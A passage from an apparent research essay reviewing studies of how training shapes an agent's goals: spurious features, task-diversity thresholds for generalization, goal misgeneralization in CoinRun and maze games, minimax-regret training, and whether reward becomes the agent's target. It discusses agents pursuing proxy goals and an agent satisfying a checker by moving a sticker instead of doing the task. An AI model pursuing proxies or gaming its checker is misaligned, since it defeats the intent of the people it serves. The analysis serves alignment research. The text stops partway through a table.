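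Accuracy shows which features a network uses, but the network may contain others. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a set of images of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the usual version, 95% of the training images have a matching background. A network trained on them with ERM was 73.8% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background. When the same birds appeared on plain grey, its accuracy in the worse group was 93.7%. In a version where every training background matched, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. Both networks could identify the birds well, but the background often led them to the wrong answer.

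Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the network's last layer, which weighs its features to produce an answer, with a new one trained on a small dataset in which all combinations were equally common. They left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. In a hair-color recognition task where the person's gender was the misleading cue, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

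The network usually represented both features, except when a simple cue predicted the label perfectly and the proper feature, such as the difference between cars and trucks in small photographs, was much harder to learn. In that case, it did not represent the proper feature well. Kirichenko and colleagues cite follow-up work by Izmailov and colleagues, who found that the features ERM learns are highly competitive with those learned by specialized methods.

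This fits poorly with premise 2, that training *discards* what varies. In these networks, training mostly set how much weight each feature got, and a short second round of training was enough to change that weighting. Here the change shifted weight toward the bird, but a later curriculum could presumably restore a neglected cue in the same way.

Large networks can also fail to learn invariance when the objective rewards it, because they can often fit every training example (*interpolation*). In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) studied a linear model with two training environments and two sets of features, only one of which relates to the label in the same way in both environments. They proved that, in some cases with many more dimensions than examples, any classifier that separates all the training data by a clear margin will very probably do no better than chance in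 the least favorable environment. An invariant classifier that fits the data just as well may exist, but the data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the others.

In the simulations, penalties for variation between environments helped when there were few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the networks began to interpolate, meaning they fit the training data exactly, and the advantage faded until invariant risk minimization (IRM) was almost exactly as accurate as ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM). A two-stage method did work. It trained a separate classifier for each environment on half of the data, then used the other half to combine the classifiers under an invariance constraint.

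The theorem is about a fixed training set, so it applies less directly to a generator that never produces the same room twice. Training repeatedly on a few thousand hand-made tasks is closer to the case Wald and colleagues describe.

### Recognizing the environment

In the cases so far, using a cue that misleads in some environments has always caused errors there. A network can avoid these errors if its input shows which environment it is in. Suppose color matches the label in 90% of the images with a white border and in 10% of those with a black border, and both kinds are equally common. Across all the images, color matches the label half the time, so it looks useless. But a network that also uses the border can predict the label that color suggests when the border is white and the opposite label when it is black. It will then be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that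 uses shape.

IRM would not rule this out. The network uses the border to recognize the environment, and reverses color when the border is black. The resulting feature has exactly the same relation to the label in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's constraint, and its error is lower than that of shape.

If the input reveals the environment and the network is flexible enough, minimizing the pooled error splits into a separate problem for each environment. The best overall solution then uses the best predictor for each one, including all its local cues. Wald and colleagues set this possibility aside because a new hospital, for example, is not one of the hospitals in the training data. Gupta and colleagues use it by letting a model read unlabeled examples from a new environment as they arrive, so that it can identify the kind of environment and move toward the best predictor for it. This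 significantly improved accuracy in unfamiliar environments.

Recognizing the environment also bypasses the mechanism that Xu and colleagues describe, in which alternation suppresses a cue because both environments act on the same weight. If a weight is active only in the environment where s = +3, the environment where s = −2 never shrinks it. With η = 0.4, the weight grows by a factor of 2.2 each time the s = +3 environment comes up and stays the same in between.

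In the rooms, a habit tied to red floors helps only if red floors come up again, which is one reason the number and variety of tasks matter. But even in an endless supply of new rooms, some *kinds* of rooms may keep returning.

### What a language model's curriculum resembles

Prompts usually make it obvious whether the task is a math problem, a program to repair or a game. Training a language model on a mixture of these is probably closest to pooled training with recognizable environments, where ordinary training puts the least pressure on a model to discard local cues. Such a model would probably keep separate habits for the kinds of tasks it can recognize, along with habits that work in all of them. Variation would still remove cues that are unrelated to success within each kind of task, such as variable names in a program.

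In Xu and colleagues' result for single-environment batches, the environment changes from one step to the next, so the result may not carry over to a curriculum that trains on one kind of task for a while and then moves on to another. If a phase lasts for thousands of steps, a cue can grow to full strength in one phase and fade in the next, and the cues the model ends up with may depend mainly on which phase came last.

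None of these works examines how developers assemble batches for reinforcement learning on language models. The theorem also assumes a learner that sees correct answers to a fixed supply of questions, while an agent's own behavior affects what data it gets. Developers usually train language models with optimizers that rescale each step, so it is hard to say what would count as a large step. To test the effect directly, researchers could plant a cue that helps in some tasks and misleads in others, then train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with mixed batches and one with a single environment per batch. Running the test both with and without a visible sign of which kind of task the model faces would separate the effect of alternating between environments from the effect of recognizing them.

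## How many tasks it takes for a general solution to replace memorized ones

A network that recognizes which environment it is in can memorize a separate solution for each one, but it needs more solutions as training adds environments. At some point, a single general solution may become easier to learn than all the separate ones. Researchers have looked for that point mostly with small networks and artificial problems, for which they can calculate both the best memorized solution and the best general one.

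### A pool of regression problems

The central experiment concerns *in-context learning*, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied it in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random list of eight numbers and

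y = w · x + noise

For each new x, the network has to predict y from the earlier pairs of x and y. Raventós and colleagues first drew a pool of M tasks at random. Every training sequence used one task from the pool, with new values of x and new noise. After training, they tested the network on tasks from the pool and on tasks outside it.

They compared the network with two predictors. One considers only the tasks in the pool and averages them, giving more weight to tasks that fit the pairs so far:

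ŵ = Σᵢ qᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where qᵢ is proportional to exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²)

Sᵢ is the total squared error of task i on those pairs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that can fit any w:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X and y contain the pairs seen so far, and I is the identity matrix. Each predictor is Bayes-optimal for its own set of tasks, so no other method has a lower expected error there. Suppose each task is a single slope and the pool contains only slopes 1 and 3. Given enough examples from a line with slope 2.5, the pool predictor settles on 3, while ridge regression approaches 2.5.

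The pool predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, however large the pool is. If training always reached that minimum, every network would imitate the pool predictor. Networks trained on pools of up to about 64 tasks did imitate it. Networks trained on larger pools did much better than the pool predictor on new tasks, but their training error was above the minimum.

To find where the switch happens, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences per task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. With about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, the extra data made the network's predictions less like ridge regression. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and beyond that point the extra data made the predictions more like ridge regression.

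| Network or setting | Tasks at the switch |
|---|---|
| Base network, 8 layers | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Small network, 4 layers | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| 16 numbers per task instead of 8 | about 33,000 |
| 32 numbers per task | about 66,000 |
| Stronger weight decay | fewer |
| Wider or deeper small network | more |
| Wider base network | no change |

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. It lowered the threshold, but it also made the predictions worse.

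The effect of dimension is the most relevant to the rooms. Doubling the length of w roughly doubled the threshold, even though the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible w's grows exponentially with that length. So the network didn't need to train on nearly every possible task, and a room generator presumably wouldn't have to produce every arrangement of furniture either. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) similarly finds, in a simplified network, that problems with more dimensions need more tasks.

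Image classification has a threshold of the same order of magnitude. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made tasks from the MNIST digits by scrambling the pixels and reassigning the labels at random. The network read a series of labeled images from one task and had to label the next. When trained on few tasks, it memorized them and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it was facing. It learned unfamiliar tasks only when trained on at least 8,192. It then reached 73.7% accuracy on new scramblings of the digits after 99 examples, and 62.2% on pictures of clothing, which were not in its training data.

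The middle phase is easy to misread. An agent that improves during an episode may only be finding the right entry in its list.

More tasks did not always help either. Kirsch and colleagues found that with very many tasks and small batches, the network was still on a plateau after 50,000 steps, having neither memorized the tasks nor learned a general method. Using one fixed assignment of labels for part of every batch removed the plateau. A network may therefore learn a general method sooner if some of its training tasks repeat.

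### Learning speed and complexity

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) found that a small transformer switched from memorizing to generalizing for a reason other than the obvious one, running out of room to memorize. The network had to give an item's label, which it could either recall from training or look up in the input, where another copy of the item always appeared with its label.

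Largely separate parts of the network learned to recall labels and to look them up. Recall took longer to learn when there were more item-label pairs, while looking up improved very slowly and then suddenly. If the network learned recall first, almost no error was left for the other part to learn from. Looking up replaced recall at about 10,000 pairs. Near that number, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with one solution or the other, rarely a mixture. Two agents trained on the same curriculum could differ in the same way.

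Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat a network's behavior as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor and a general one. The logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

N is the number of training steps and D the number of tasks. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's error is on the training tasks. The last term is the extra complexity of memorizing, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data. With only three constants, α, β and γ, fitted to trained networks, the formula predicted the networks' answers very closely in three kinds of problems, including the regression task.

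Early in training N is small, so complexity dominates and the simpler, general method is ahead. As training goes on, the first term grows and memorizing can overtake it. This happens at

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make memorizing more complex and reduce its error advantage over the general solution, so N* grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple N*. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorized more, which agrees with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network.

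The number of tasks may matter partly because, with a fixed amount of training, a larger pool leaves less data for each task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) varied the two separately, using rare tasks that together made up 10% of the training data, and attributes a similar switch to the drop in data per task. Widening the network from 32 to 512 units moved the switch from about 32 rare tasks to about 390. This explanation fits poorly with the regression result, where extra data per task strengthened the general method when the number of tasks was above the threshold. If it is right, a generator that never repeats a room is the most favorable case for a general method, because each room supplies only one episode.

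### General solutions that do not last

A network can learn a general method and later lose it, which researchers call *transience*. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this with sequences of symbols from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The number of chains in the training pool led to three outcomes:

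- Below about 94 chains, the network memorized the chains and never learned the best general method.
- Between about 94 and 7,000, it learned that method first and then, with enough training, replaced it with memorized chains.
- Above about 7,000, it apparently kept the general method indefinitely.

The lower threshold depended on how fast different parts of the network learned relative to each other. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the part responsible for the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they fed the identity of the current chain directly into a late layer, it rose about tenfold. Prompts often reveal the kind of task to a language model, so if the effect carries over, language models would need training on far more kinds of tasks before a single method replaced their memorized solutions.

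The upper threshold is less certain. Gibson and colleagues attribute it to the network's limited capacity to store chains, but they estimated it by extrapolating from how quickly the time to memorization grew. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks their networks kept drifting slowly toward memorization, so a general method might look permanent only because training stops before memorization replaces it. Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift above their threshold, even after training the small network four times as long. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reproduced the regression threshold but reached no firm conclusion about why transience stops there.

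Later theory has not settled the question. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a period in which the general solution is stable before the specialized one takes over, and shows that this period lengthens as tasks become more diverse. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the general solution as a rough approximation that the network passes through on its way to memorizing.

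Premise 2 of the invariance argument assumes that an agent discards task details only once. If training repeats the same few thousand tasks for long enough, the details that a general method does not use may become useful again.

### Game levels and language-model agents

Procgen, a reinforcement learning benchmark, is a closer counterpart to the rooms. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* as a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the layout and contents of each level. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on the full range of levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on unseen ones. Agents began to generalize at around 500 training levels, and it took as many as 10,000 to close the gap between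 training and unseen levels.

In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the *training* levels. The general method helped the agent earn reward here, although it had raised the network's training error in the regression experiment. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as an implicit curriculum.

Agents trained without this variety, always meeting the levels in the same order, became competent at the first several. When the order became random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

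Larger networks did better on unseen levels in Procgen, but larger networks memorized more in the regression experiments. Kirsch and colleagues also found that a network could be too small to learn the general method at all. It is therefore hard to predict from these experiments whether scaling up a frontier model would raise or lower the number of environments it needs.

Studies of language models count whole kinds of problems. In *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), an environment is a program that generates endless problems of one kind, such as Sudoku or sorting, and another that checks the answers. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better with each larger collection. A single environment could supply unlimited problems, so more data of one kind could not replace more kinds. *A Deep Dive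 into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly found that 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments improved results on math tests more than 25,000 real programming-contest problems did.

*Agent-World* (2026) trained agents that use software tools on up to 1,978 environments. Their average score on four sets of tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The clearest jumps came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, after which the gains shrank. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85, though the last step added only ten.

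None of these curves gives a threshold that can be compared with the 10,000 levels in Procgen. A pretrained model already has many general methods, and a rising score on new tests does not show that it has stopped using memorized ones. The units also differ. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for using "environment scaling" to mean three different things: collecting more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, and building worlds with new rules. Ten thousand levels of one game vary much less than 256 kinds of problems, each with its own checker.

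### What the general solution contains

In the regression experiment, a network above the threshold has learned how to get from examples to an answer. The formula for the training error was also the same for every task, but the network never received that error as an input. The network infers the hidden task, w, from the examples, and w corresponds to the request in the rooms. By analogy, a room agent above its threshold would have learned to read a request, find the object and carry it to the marked spot.

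That counts against one of the four goals that could explain a perfect record, the bundle of local habits, at least when the habits are specific to particular rooms. A habit that works in every room the generator produces, such as looking near a door, would survive.

The number of rooms does not help us tell whether the agent's goal is to fetch the object or to make the checker output 1, because both goals lead to the same general method in ordinary rooms. The number of rooms at which reasoning about the checker starts to increase reward is a separate quantity that depends on how often such reasoning earns reward that fetching does not.

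## What agents kept in goal misgeneralization experiments

To find out which of two goals an agent has learned, researchers train it where both goals call for the same behavior, then test it where they call for different behavior. One possible result is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. These experiments test premise 2, that training discards what varies, and premise 4, that what training retains directs the agent's behavior.

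### Four games

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using modified Procgen games. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, about ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues' agents needed to play unseen levels as well as familiar ones. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain what the agents did.

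In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In the modified training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The table shows what was constant in each game and what the agent did once the constants no longer occurred together.

| Game | Constant in training | Changed in the test | What the agent pursued |
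|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end, beside a wall | Coin in a random place | The right end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | The upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Target both yellow and a diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red line | The yellow gem, 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Keys, routinely collecting all of them before opening the remaining chests |

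The maze with a line is the cleanest case. The target's position varied, so the agent could not rely on location, but color and shape were equally constant and the agent could have kept either. (Cotra's example of an agent that preferred yellow things to gems resembles this experiment, although here the original target was a line.)

The keys-and-chests experiment is less clear-cut, because collecting keys was never a perfect stand-in for the intended task. The agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. While chests were plentiful, an agent that concentrated on keys did well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

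CoinRun had more than one misleading constant. The right end of the level also had a wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and continued right through it every time. "Move right" therefore describes its goal better than "go to the wall".

The same network also contained a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates help to adjust the policy during training, but the critic does not choose actions. It had learned something different from the policy, giving its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The policy then took the agent past that spot.

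This complicates premise 4. Training explicitly fits the critic to reward, and the critic retained a constant that predicted reward, but the policy followed a different constant. Finding a feature in a network therefore doesn't establish that the agent pursues it.

The agents' behavior was still purposeful enough to count as pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to check this, which compares how well an agent's path fits models of an agent heading for some goal and models of a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it. They tried it on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. The probability of the goal-seeking model was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the wrong place and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point. They didn't apply the method to the game-playing agents because it needs a list of possible goals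 and soon becomes impractical in complex environments.

### How much variation removes a false constant

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels, to see how easily training could correct the CoinRun agent. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels made agents go for it much more often in the test, and larger shares helped further.

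Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with different coin positions. When they placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere in a level. When the coin was always at the end during training, the agent's test score was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests it collected coins only by chance. Langosco and colleagues' agent did slightly better than one that ignored the coin. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a similar small advantage in its own standard agent could come simply from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

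In these levels, variation worked much as premise 2 predicts. Going right was no longer always correct, but the agent could see the coin, and going to it worked in every level. Having many levels was not enough to produce this effect, because the original 100,000 varied in many ways but always had the coin at the end.

The agent's reliance on location was harder to remove in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region in the upper right where the cheese could be. Performance on mazes with randomly placed cheese improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large, even though "go to the corner" was no longer an invariant.

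Shah and colleagues point out that a developer has to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter, because every training process leaves many features fixed, including features of the wider world that nobody thinks of as part of the task. In their example, an assistant trained before a pandemic learns to book restaurant tables for a user who meets friends for dinner. It could not learn from more pre-pandemic examples whether the user values the restaurant or the friends' company.

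### Why average reward can miss rare levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain how a false goal can survive even when some training levels count against it. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a *proxy goal*, such as reaching the corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. (The *return* is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards counting for less.)

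In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels in later use. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing. The risk is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average return, and α is at most ε, then training can stop at this policy. In later use, its average return can be more than βC below the best.

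In the rooms, for example, the marked spot might be near a door in 99% of cases. An agent that always delivers objects to the nearest door would lose at most one percentage point of J, the average success rate. If training stops within two points of the best possible J, it may stop at this agent. The agent could then fail every time in a building where no marked spot is near a door. The theorem proves only that this can happen. The network and the training method determine which acceptable policy training finds.

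Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible return in a level:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. *Minimax* regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret in any level is smallest:

minimize over π: max over θ of G(π, θ)

How often a level comes up no longer matters. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy does as well as possible in every level and so has zero regret in all of them. Any policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, however rare the level is. This rules out a corner-seeking policy that loses more than ε in even one level. Dennis and colleagues approximate this minimax-regret objective with a maze designer that looks for mazes a rival agent solves better than the learner.

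The guarantee assumes that training can produce levels that separate the proxy from the true goal, and that the reward in those levels favors the true goal. The second assumption matters for the invariance argument because the method protects whichever goal the reward favors, even if the designers intended another. In a room with a loose sticker, for example, the checker gives a 1 to an agent that moves the sticker and a 0 to an agent that brings the cup. Regret would then be high for the agent doing the intended task, and a program that searched for high regret would generate more such rooms.

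### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds: one where cheese was usually in the corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. Some training levels were built to separate the two goals, and the researchers varied the share of these levels from 0.001% to 10%. They also trained some agents without these levels and others only on them. For comparison, they used ordinary training on levels drawn at random from the same mixture.

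In the corner maze and in keys and chests, agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels separated it from the intended goal. On the dish maze, about 1% was enough. Even with a 1% threshold, an agent could still learn to follow a cue that fails in one level out of several hundred, which an exact search for invariance would reject. Training for much longer on the dish maze helped only slightly.

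The regret-based methods kept a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on those. One of them, ACCEL, also made small random changes to levels to produce similar ones. In the corner maze, every regret-based version produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the levels placed it away from the corner, and some versions did so with fewer such levels. When ACCEL used exact calculations of the best possible return, its agents were robust in all three environments at every nonzero share, down to 0.001%.

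Developers usually cannot calculate the best possible return, so the more realistic versions estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved in a level. This worked poorly in keys and chests, where agents rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests. Their highest returns in those levels fell short of the best possible return, so the estimated regret was too low. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests.

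The methods also worked poorly when levels that distinguished the goals were very rare, because the program had to find such a level before it could repeat it. When training started with no such levels, only a version of ACCEL could prevent the failure, because its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

The 10% threshold seems hard to reconcile with the CoinRun result, where 2% helped so much. The games, networks and ways of placing objects differ, so there is probably no general figure for how often a false constant has to fail during training before agents stop relying on it.

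### Choosing between color and shape

If two features are equally constant, something else must determine which one an agent learns to pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this on a larger scale, with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object, and some trained with a second object present that earned no reward.

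For the test, Brown and Young placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including shapes no agent had seen in training, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair. Training had never rewarded an agent for choosing consistently between such objects.

The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the object with the higher score was the one chosen more often 89.73% of the time. This supports a limited form of premise 4, in that features rewarded in training still guided behavior in situations that training had not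 covered.

Among the 12 agents trained in a single stage with no second object in the maze, shape generally influenced choices more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the color of the walls, had the weakest. But the outcome depended on which features were paired. Although red was equally constant for both agents, one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

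Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their use of a convolutional network, a kind of image-processing network. Langosco and colleagues' agent also used one, yet it chose the yellow gem over the red line. So a feature's *salience*, or how readily a network learns to rely on it, must also depend on the images or on other details of training.

### Goals left over from earlier training

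Agents trained in two stages also kept pursuing features that had earned reward only in the first stage. For example, an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds. In Brown and Young's experiments, agents pursued a feature only if it had earned reward at some point in training, but it didn't have to earn reward throughout.

If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. The first agent already went for red things, so it could succeed in the second stage without learning much about crosses.

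Brown and Young explain these effects with a model called *latent policy gradients*. The model replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The probability that an agent reaches an object, when it is the only one in the maze, is

P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ), where v = φ · Sw

φ is a list of ones and zeros that records the object's color and shape, and v is the value the agent places on the object. S is a grid of numbers, the same for every agent, that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.

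The simulated training raises P, with a bonus for staying undecided whose weight is τ. The bonus stops v from growing beyond 1/τ. Without a second object in the maze, training to that limit changes w to

w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The fraction is the remaining shortfall in the target's value, so the correction is small when the target is already valuable. Sᵀφ divides that correction among the features according to their salience.

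Suppose all features are equally salient and do not affect each other, all values start at zero, and training raises the target's value to 2. An agent that trains on a red diamond ends up valuing red and diamond at 1 each. When it moves on to a red cross, red already supplies half of the required value, so training splits the remaining 1 between red and cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
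|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The old value for diamonds persists because nothing in the second stage changes it. Crosses gain only half as much value as they would without the earlier training, and reversing the order of the stages reverses which shape the agent prefers. If the two targets share no feature, order makes no difference in this simple version. This agrees with the experiment, where such agents showed no strong order effects.

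More salient features receive a larger share of the correction. In the fitted model, the strengths were about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. Cross therefore gets most of the value when the target is a red cross, while red gets slightly more than half when the target is a red diamond. This division is consistent with the two agents' different preferences.

Brown and Young measured how far the model's predictions were from the observed choices, with zero meaning a perfect match. The model's average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming that all outcomes were equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so earlier training mattered. A version that used both stages but not their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Order can decide the outcome when targets share a feature, but across all the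 agents it mattered much less than which targets they had trained on.

The evidence comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with each agent trained once, in at most two stages. The ranking of features found there probably does not carry over to other systems. The persistence of earlier goals is more likely to matter elsewhere, for instance in language models, which already have strong tendencies before reinforcement learning begins.

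This leaves a gap in the invariance argument between premise 4 and the conclusion. Color and shape were both constant and could both direct behavior, yet the agents differed in which one they favored. Even if we knew everything that stayed the same in training, we would also need to know what the network learns easily and what it had learned before to predict an agent's goal.

### An agent that could see its reward

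None of the agents described so far received its reward as an input. They saw images or grids of the game, without a score or anything representing a grader, so their behavior does not test premise 3, that the success signal is among the constants an agent could keep.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did observe its past rewards. It had to visit colored spheres in a simulated world, in an order that changed each episode. It received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for a wrong one. In some episodes, a partner bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

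For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the bot despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a policy that acted at random, though it still moved skillfully around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a loss of competence rather than a change of goal.

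The agent could see the penalties, and their meaning had not changed since training. An agent that pursued the observed reward would have had every reason to stop following the bot and try another order. Instead, this agent kept following a partner that had always been right in training, even though the success signal had also been constant and was still visible.

Results from one agent can't show how often that would happen, and the training favored following the bot in two ways. The agent could follow the bot to the right answer before making a mistake, whereas the reward came only after each visit. Training also included a separate objective of predicting the bot's position, which probably made the bot more salient.

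Shah and colleagues relay a suggestion to fix this by training the agent with a wider range of partners. If some partners were wrong, the agent would need another way to tell whom to follow, and its recent rewards would be an obvious guide. Greater variety would then make it attend more to reward, at least as evidence about which order is correct.

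## The objection that reward shapes behavior without becoming the goal

The sphere-visiting agent could see its penalties but kept following the wrong bot. That is less surprising if reward is something training uses to change an agent, rather than something the agent receives and comes to like. Turner (2022) made this case in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and Ringer (2022) restated it in simpler language in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. If they are right, the success signal could stay constant through millions of rooms without giving the agent any reason to pursue it.

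### Where reward enters the update

The objection is easiest to check in the mathematics of a basic training method, REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the objective for a language model as

maximize over θ: E_{x∼D} E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} R(x, y)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a question drawn from a collection D, y is the model's response, R(x, y) is the reward for that response, and E means an average. In one of the paper's tasks, finding paths through graphs, R is a short program that extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the correct path. The program runs after the model has finished writing.

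To raise the average, training needs to know how it changes with the weights. For a single question,

∇ Σ_y π(y|x) R(x, y) = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π(y|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

The first step treats R as a constant, because changing the weights changes how likely each response is but not what the program awards it. The second uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π. The result is an average over the model's own responses, so training can estimate it by sampling. For each action a that the agent took in situation s, the weights change by

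Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is the step size. The last factor is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that action more likely most quickly, and it depends only on the situation, the action and the current weights. R then sets how far they move. It multiplies the update, but it is not an input to π, the policy that chose the action. Practical versions usually subtract a baseline from R, so that a worse-than-usual result makes an action less likely, but the difference is still only a multiplier.

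In the room with the checker, a reward of 1 at the end of an episode makes every action in that episode slightly more likely, including a pointless lap around the table. Under the plain formula, a reward of 0 leaves the probabilities of those actions unchanged.

### Which computations a reward strengthens

Suppose the agent has to choose between carrying the cup to the marked spot and doing something else. Two computations inside the network can influence the choice. One, f, tracks where the requested object should go, and the other, k, tracks what would satisfy the checker. Each equals 1 if it favors carrying the cup, −1 if it favors the alternative and 0 if it is inactive. The probability of carrying the cup is

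P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = u·f + v·k

and u and v are weights that training can change. After a rewarded delivery, the formula above changes u by αR(1 − P)f and v by αR(1 − P)k. After a rewarded alternative, the changes are −αRPf and −αRPk. The table shows one update with R = 1, P = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

| Situation | Rewarded action | f | k | Change in u | Change in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
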